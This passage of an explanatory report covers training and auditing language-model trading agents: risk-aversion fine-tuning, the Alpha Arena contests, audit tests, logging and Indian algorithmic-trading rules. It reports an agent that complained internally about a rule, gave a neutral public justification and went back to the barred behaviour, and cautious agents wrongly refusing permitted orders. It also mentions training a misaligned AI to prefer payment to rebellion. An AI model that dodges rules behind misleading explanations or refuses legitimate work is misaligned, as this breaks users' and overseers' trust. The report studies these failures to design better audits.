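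A trading dataset should therefore mention the loss in different places and include cases where it should change the answer. This may make the training less effective, since Gupta and colleagues found that taking the hint's correctness into account mostly weakened it.

### Experiments on reducing risk-taking

Training can set a model's attitude to simple gambles quite precisely. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), researchers trained six small models to choose between lotteries according to a given utility function. After DPO, the models made the target choice 85% to 98% of the time. One target was risk-seeking and another followed prospect theory, so the same method could train a model to seek risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar precision with simple portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B, trained toward a risk-aversion value of 0.0045, had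 a measured value of 0.00456.

Caution learned from small gambles carries over only partly to larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The rate of safe choices rose from 2% to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning and 52% with DPO. The researchers wanted a misaligned AI to prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion, so most of the gambles concerned the AI's own resources.

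Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, had the same aim but trained a general trait. They wrote a description that included "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the exponential utility above, with *a* = 0.01. They put this description in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained another copy to respond like the first without the description.

When the format of the question changed, the two Qwen models given this training made safe choices in 90% and 95% of cases at best, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. When the researchers replaced the fixed options with a budget to divide freely, the directly trained models often put all of it into the gamble. That is worrying for trading, where an agent usually decides how much to invest rather than choosing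 from a list.

The trait also carried over less well to money held for a user than to computing time. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

Other kinds of training may help too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models were insensitive to whether a choice was described as a gain or a loss, and suggests that training in mathematics is a key reason. An agent built on such a model might start out less prone to chasing losses.

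### A paper with unreliable figures

*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Du, 2025) reports a 24.3% reduction in loss chasing, but this doesn't show that a trading agent would chase losses less. The paper's measure of risk combines factual errors, controversy and uncertainty in text, and involves no money. In its example of loss chasing, a model gets a historical fact wrong and then offers a more speculative one.

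The paper also reports the reduction inconsistently, as 24.3% in the abstract and 52.4% in the results. The larger figure compares a trained 70-billion-parameter model with a different model, GPT-4, so it does not isolate the effect of training. The paper reports no sample sizes for these tests. Its formula for overconfidence subtracts the reciprocal of uncertainty from confidence. If confidence and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1, the result cannot be above zero, yet the paper reports 0.234 for GPT-4.

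Du's suggestion that a model should accept less risk after recent errors may still be worth testing, but the numbers don't predict how a trading agent would behave.

### Training, prompts and outside limits

An individual user's mandate belongs in the prompt, because retraining a model each time the user's plans change would be impractical. Prompts can also convey general caution. All four models that Dhoot and colleagues tested readily followed the written description, whereas putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt did not help in the lottery experiments. The lottery experiments used older models, which may explain the difference, but a clear description may also work better than a list of choices. However, an agent can lose instructions given in a prompt, as happened with the deleted emails.

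What a model learns in training persists when the prompt is gone, but training can't include each user's own figures, such as the $8,500. One possible compromise is a model whose caution the user can adjust. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, though for avoiding harmful text rather than for investing.

Limits in outside software are the most dependable of the three. The software can also record why it rejected an order, which Wang and colleagues note is hard to get from a trained model. But software can fail too. Naja and colleagues report that at Hygentra, whose agents had no special training for trading, a configuration setting turned off the automatic stops from 13 to 25 August. Developers need all three, because an agent trained to respect its limits might notice that a stop had not worked, and it can also handle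 matters that software can't check, such as a user's layoff.

### From simulation to a live account

An agent that behaves well in a simulator may not do so in a live account. A simulator might fill every order at the last quoted price, and an agent could learn to profit from that. In a live account, orders move prices, data arrives late, and users change their minds or send messages in the middle of the night. The training experiments above used invented gambles, past prices or simulated markets, so none of them tested whether an agent keeps a real user's mandate.

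Even the evidence from simulations is often weak. Xia and colleagues found reports of time-ordered data for only 50 of the 80 trading systems they examined. Without that order, later prices can leak into training. The drop in Sun and colleagues' US results also shows that what a model learns in one market can fail in another during the same months.

Compliance should carry over from training to live trading better than profit does, because "don't exceed 42% in stocks" means the same in any market, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. A developer should train the agent with realistic costs, delays and failed orders, then start with small live accounts under limits enforced outside the agent.

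### When caution becomes refusal

Training for caution can make an agent refuse legitimate orders. After character training, one of Dhoot and colleagues' Gemma models was too cautious on every question testing whether it would still accept a good bet. Ordinary safety training may have a similar effect. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk, even when prompts encouraged risk-taking.

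To fix this, the developer should include risky but permitted orders in the training data. If a user can afford to lose $200 and the mandate allows spending it on options, the agent should place the order after one clear warning, and a refusal should count as a failure. The developer should report both wrongful refusals and broken limits, because an agent could avoid breaking any limits by refusing every order, or avoid wrongful refusals by obeying every order.

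## Auditing a trading agent

An auditor of a trading agent has to check separately whether the agent made money and whether it acted as the user authorised. An agent may earn $120 a month for years while ignoring a ban on options. Another may buy exactly the stock fund in its mandate and lose 20%. Among Hygentra's four agents, the one with the best results was also the only one to break its limit of five open positions. Naja and colleagues report that in one run it held up to seven and stayed above five for 28 days.

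### Why returns take years to judge

As in a backtest, the Sharpe ratio compares an agent's average return above that of a safe asset with how much its returns vary. To see whether a positive average is more than luck, an auditor can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it. The result is the t-statistic, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for a significant result. With an annual Sharpe ratio S and T years of returns that are independent of one another,

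t = S√T.

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, slightly better than a typical stock fund, therefore needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years for an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. The chance is only even because luck can push the measured ratio down as well as up. An 80% chance takes about 32 years. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would show only that the agent beat cash.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models through three past periods of the US stock market, for 91 runs in total. Wang split each return into a part explained by the amount and kind of stock the agent held, and a remainder called alpha, which would include any skill at picking shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha. Each run covered only about a year, so the typical standard error was 7.2% a year, and an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance.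 Changing only the random seed moved a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a user who chooses an agent by its return over the last year is relying largely on luck.

A change in behavior was much easier to detect. In another experiment, Wang added a rule to the prompt to hold 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna held less in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by about 30 percentage points. If the rule had made no difference, the chance of stock holdings being lower in all six pairs would have been 1 in 64.

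### What the trading contests show

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, is the best-known contest in which language models trade real money. In the first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price rising or falling. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. The models' goal was to maximise profit. Every two to three minutes, each model received the same prompt, filled in with current prices, technical indicators and the state of its own account, but no news. Each order had to include a profit target, a stop price and a condition that would cancel the plan.

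After 17 days, Qwen3-Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) puts Claude's loss at 31% instead of 42%, but lists the same models as profitable.

Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025. For two weeks, eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks. They competed in four contests, and each model had $10,000 in each contest. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict stops, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one loosened the limits on leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest that showed rivals' results.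 Sina reports that it gained 34.6% there and 12.1% across all four contests.

Season two had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to run it for longer, let the models search the web, and test models of its own. Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and the median model made money in only two.

The contests do provide some evidence about conduct, because Nof1 publishes the models' prompts, reasoning and orders. In one trade from the first season, Claude bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin with an account worth about $10,300. It declared a stop, a target and a risk of $997, and kept to this plan through 443 consecutive checks until the price hit the target. A position more than six times the size of the account would be a serious breach of the car buyer's mandate, but it broke no rule here, since the goal was profit and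 the contest allowed leverage of up to 20 to one. So the trade is evidence that Claude could follow its own exit plan, but not that it would respect a cautious user's limits.

No contestant had a user who gave vague instructions, let an approval become outdated or demanded that the model win back losses. The first season also ruled out one form of loss chasing, because a model could not add to an open position. The models' behavior varied a lot between seasons. Qwen made 43 trades in the whole first season and 1,418 in one contest of the next. Grok made 158 in that same contest, with the same prompt as Qwen. After early tests, Nof1 had rewritten the first season's prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions, so some of what looks like a model's character may come from the prompt.

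### Tests and measures of conduct

An auditor can test how an agent handles a difficult situation without waiting for one to arise in a live account. The auditor can create the situation in a simulated account, with a mandate and scripted messages from the user, and record what the agent does.

| Situation | Failure | Opposite failure |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate doesn't give the purpose of the money | Buys without asking | Asks even when the mandate gives the purpose |
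| The account is close to its loss limit | Buys so much that the fall it planned for would break the limit | Refuses a purchase that leaves enough room |
| The account is below its loss limit | Places or keeps an order that adds risk | Blocks a sale or a withdrawal |
| The user's approval is out of date | Places the order anyway | Rejects an approval that is still valid |
| The user wants to win losses back | Adds risk before an agreed waiting period ends | Still refuses after the user confirms a new limit |

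For each situation, the violation rate is

v = trials with the failure / all trials of that situation.

The auditor should also calculate a rate for the opposite failure and keep all the rates separate, because an average can hide a serious fault. An agent that fails half the trials in one situation and none in the other four has an average violation rate of 10%.

When a mandate is vague, the auditor should decide before running the agent which responses are acceptable, because almost any purchase can look reasonable afterwards. The auditor should also test each case with several wordings. Nof1 found that models behaved inconsistently when a prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

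Near the limit, the auditor can partly calculate the right answer. Suppose the car buyer's stock fund has fallen from $4,200 to $3,100, so the account is worth $8,900. The agent planned for a total fall of 35%, which would take the fund to $2,730 and the account to $8,530, only $30 above the limit. Each extra dollar of stocks bought now would lose about 12 cents if the fund fell that far, so the agent can buy at most about $250 more, and the auditor can count any larger purchase as a failure. The tests should include a crash, because agents may trade very differently in one. In Wang's runs of the 2020 crash, agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they sold most of their shares before the recovery.

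Once the account is below the limit, the auditor should count the orders the agent submits separately from the orders that reach the market. If the broker's software blocks every forbidden purchase, the user is safe, but the model may still be submitting orders for them, so the auditor should run some trials with those checks switched off. The auditor should also record how long the agent takes to report the breach and whether it cancels pending purchases.

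A further measure covers losses on single positions. For a losing trade i, let ℓᵢ be the loss and sᵢ the loss the agent declared it would accept when it opened the position. Loss containment is

K = 1 − Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − sᵢ) / Σ ℓᵢ.

If the agent buys 60 shares of Halden at $50 with a stop at $45, it declares a potential loss of $300. If the shares sell at $43, the actual loss is $420, which is $120 more than declared. K, the share of the loss that falls within the stop, is then 71%. Naja and colleagues report a K of 97.5% for Hygentra's agents. An agent could raise its K by declaring very wide stops, so the auditor should also check that the stops fit the mandate.

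The auditor can test how the agent handles stale approvals by reusing the Halden request, which allowed 60 shares at no more than $51 and expired at 3:30 pm. In one version the user approves at 3:45 pm, in another the price has risen to $56, and in a third the agent has changed the order to 90 shares. The agent should buy only in a fourth version, where the approval is valid.

The cases about winning back losses need to cover mandates with and without the 24-hour wait, because the right response depends on the wait.

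The simulator should sometimes reject an order or fill only half of it. In the Prediction Arena contest, Zhang and colleagues found that the exchange often rejected live orders because nobody would trade at the model's price, while simulated orders always went through. An agent that has seen only perfect fills may not notice that its order for a protective option failed.

### The matched-history test

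Loss chasing needs a separate test because an agent can have good reasons to trade differently after a loss. A matched-history test gives an agent the same account and market twice, once after gains and once after losses. It is hard to change the history without changing anything else that should affect the next trade.

Suppose the agent once suggested equally risky shares in two invented companies, Halden and Orvik. Halden then fell 20% and Orvik rose 20%. One user deposited $10,000, put $5,000 into Halden and lost $1,000. Another deposited $8,000, put $5,000 into Orvik and made $1,000. Both have since sold their shares, so each account holds $9,000 in cash. Both users now ask the agent to invest that cash under identical mandates.

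| Good reason to act differently | How the test removes it |
|---|---|
| The user has less left to lose | Both accounts hold $9,000 and have a limit of $7,500 |
| The user's needs or wealth differ | Both users state the same plans, income and other savings |
| The results say something about the agent's skill | Both records contain the same two suggestions and their results |
| A loss can reduce tax | Both accounts are US retirement accounts, where losing trades save no tax |
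| The market has changed | Both have the same date, prices and news |

In half the trials, Halden should be the share that rises, so that the agent's opinion of either company cannot explain the result.

The auditor then measures the risk in the portfolio the agent chooses. One measure is the planned loss, meaning what the account would lose if all shares fell 35%, plus the largest possible loss on any options. If R is the average planned loss across many trials, the effect of the history is

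Δ = R(after a loss) − R(after a gain).

If the agent plans for an average loss of $700 after an earlier loss and $560 after an earlier gain, Δ is $140. A third group of users, who deposited $9,000 and bought neither share, helps explain the difference. If their average is also about $560, the earlier loss made the agent take more risk. If it is about $700, the earlier gain made the agent more careful, which isn't loss chasing.

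This comparison is cleaner than the slot machine measure described earlier, which rises when a model merely repeats its stake from a smaller balance.

A Δ near zero is a good result only if the agent's choices depend on the account. The auditor should therefore also change one of the good reasons, for example by raising the limit from $7,500 to $8,500. The agent now has $500 to lose instead of $1,500, so its planned loss should drop. An agent that always chooses the same portfolio would pass the first comparison but fail this one.

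In this version the user chose which share to buy, and an agent might react more strongly to a loss it caused itself. To test this, the auditor can let the agent choose the shares, randomly assign them to rise or fall, and then add or remove cash to bring every account to $9,000. From the agent's point of view, the results are now evidence of its skill. A loss would be a reason to take less risk, so it can't justify taking more. An agent that takes the same risk is harder to judge, since it may be ignoring useful evidence.

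The test should also include sequences of, say, ten decisions, because the gambling experiments suggest that the danger grows when a model can choose its stake repeatedly. The auditor should count each sequence as one trial, because the two accounts match only at the start and then diverge as a result of the agent's own choices.

### How many trials an audit needs

Suppose the agent breaks the mandate in 5% of trials after a gain and 10% after a loss. The number of trials needed in each group is

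n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435. At one minute per trial, both groups together take under 15 hours, compared with 16 years for the Sharpe ratio.

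Rarer failures take more trials to measure. Telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 trials in each group. If an agent passes all n trials, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/n, so after 300 clean trials the rate is probably below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean several breaches a year for an agent that faces such situations every day.

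The formula assumes independent trials. An auditor who runs one conversation 435 times learns a lot about that conversation but little about others. It would be better to write 87 different cases and run each five times, although the auditor then needs more than 435 trials if repeats of a case tend to agree. Live records have the same problem. Hygentra's 2,627 trades amount to fewer independent trials, because from May each agent traded in two runs at once. In 31% of the second run's trades, the agent already held the same asset in the same direction in the first run.

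### What a log must hold

When a user disputes a live trade, the auditor has to reconstruct it, and FINRA has warned that an agent's reasoning can be hard to trace. For the purchase of 60 Halden shares, the log would need:

- the mandate and limits in force at that moment, with a version number;
- the account's cash, holdings and pending orders;
- the exact model, its settings and everything in its prompt, including the user's messages;
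- each tool call and its result, and each news item with its time of publication;
- the confirmation request as the user saw it, and the time of the reply;
- the order, the result of each pre-trade check, and the price, quantity and fees of the trade;
- any outage, change of settings or human intervention.

Publication times matter because an agent can't have acted on news that came out after it traded. The OpenPM benchmark applies the same rule to its records. Missing fields can make a question unanswerable. Hygentra's log has no position size for about 89% of trades, so nobody can use it to check whether the agents placed bigger bets after losses.

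An auditor with a full log can replay a trade without running the model again. Wang fed the recorded replies from all 91 runs back through the simulator and recovered every trade. Asking the model to decide again can't replace this replay, because the model may answer differently. The broker or another party outside the agent should keep the log so that the agent cannot edit it.

The log should include the model's explanation, but the explanation doesn't prove why the model made the trade. In one of Nof1's early tests, a rule barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Its internal reasoning included complaints about the rule, but the model issued a new trading plan, gave a neutral justification in the field that others could read, and then went back to holding. Internal reasoning is better evidence than a justification written for the reader, but it isn't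 proof either.

An auditor can test a stated reason by removing it. If the agent says it bought Halden because of a headline about rising sales, the auditor can run the same decision many times with and without the headline. If the agent buys equally often, the headline probably wasn't the reason. Wang did a similar test on whole runs, giving agents either no headlines or headlines about the wrong companies. Agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but neither change made their returns or decisions worse. The explanations could still be true, since a separate analysis found that good news did make agents more likely to buy, but a convincing explanation is poor evidence of a good decision.

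Robinhood says its comparison of a customer's instructions with the agent's actions will help resolve disputes, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). But it is unclear how complete the instructions would be if the customer wrote them in another company's app. Customers should keep their own copy of the mandate and any message that changes it.

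### Robustness checks that academic designs lack

An agent that behaves well in ordinary conditions may still fail in a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated 15 academic trading agents on whether they could detect a coming crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover afterwards. Twelve of the 15 got no credit on at least one of these four criteria, and none got full credit on any.

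None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model's answer. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. If the market is falling 1% a minute, a four-minute wait costs a user with $10,000 in stocks about $390. The auditor should therefore push the account past its limit while the model is still working on a decision, and time how long the system takes to block new purchases.

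Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In four of the seven, the code lacks a component that the paper or documentation describes, so an auditor should test the running system rather than rely on its description.

These ratings are a little harsh as a guide to products, because a paper gets no credit for a safeguard it doesn't show, even though a working version may have it. None of the published code can send orders to a broker, so whoever connects it to one could add the limits then, as the builders of some of the options systems described earlier have done.

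### Who could do the audit

The developer can run thousands of trials before release and repeat them after each update, but it decides which results to publish. The broker has the orders and account records, but it may earn more when agents trade more. InvestmentNews notes that Robinhood does not audit outside agents. A regulator could demand records from both developers and brokers and compare firms, though US regulators have not yet set any test for customers' agents.

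An independent tester has the least reason to rate the agent too favorably, but needs access to it. A company can help by publishing its records, as Hygentra did with its trade data and analysis code. Outsiders can repeat Hygentra's checks, but the company still chose the agents, the test period and the pass marks.

An independent tester should probably write the cases and keep them secret, and the developer and broker should provide a test account with the same model, prompt and order checks that customers get. The tester should repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt or order checks change, since Nof1 found models highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes. A regulator could require firms to publish the violation rates.

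India has gone further than the United States in making automated retail orders traceable. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a framework for retail algorithms in February 2025, and the National Stock Exchange followed with detailed standards that May. Brokers had to take part in a test session by 3 January 2026. Business Standard reported that brokers that missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for algorithmic trading from 5 January. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

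Every order from an algorithm must now carry an exchange-assigned identifier called an Algo-ID, according to Angel One's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*. Brokers must also put strategies through the exchange's approval process before anyone uses them. Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You* adds that people may share an algorithm they built only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Firms that sell "black box" strategies, whose logic customers can't see, must register as research analysts. For traders who send fewer than 10 orders a second, the main changes are practical, such as a fixed internet address, daily logouts and two-factor login.

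These rules seem to cover a language-model agent, since FYERS's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India* (2026) explains that algorithmic trading includes any activity in which a computer places, changes or cancels orders automatically. But the rules suit a fixed program better. An agent that takes minutes over each decision will never come near 10 orders a second, however much it risks on each order. It is also unclear what an exchange would be approving, because the user can change the agent's strategy with a single message. An Algo-ID can help an exchange find every order from a faulty agent, but an auditor would still need the mandate and the log to judge whether the user had authorised the orders.
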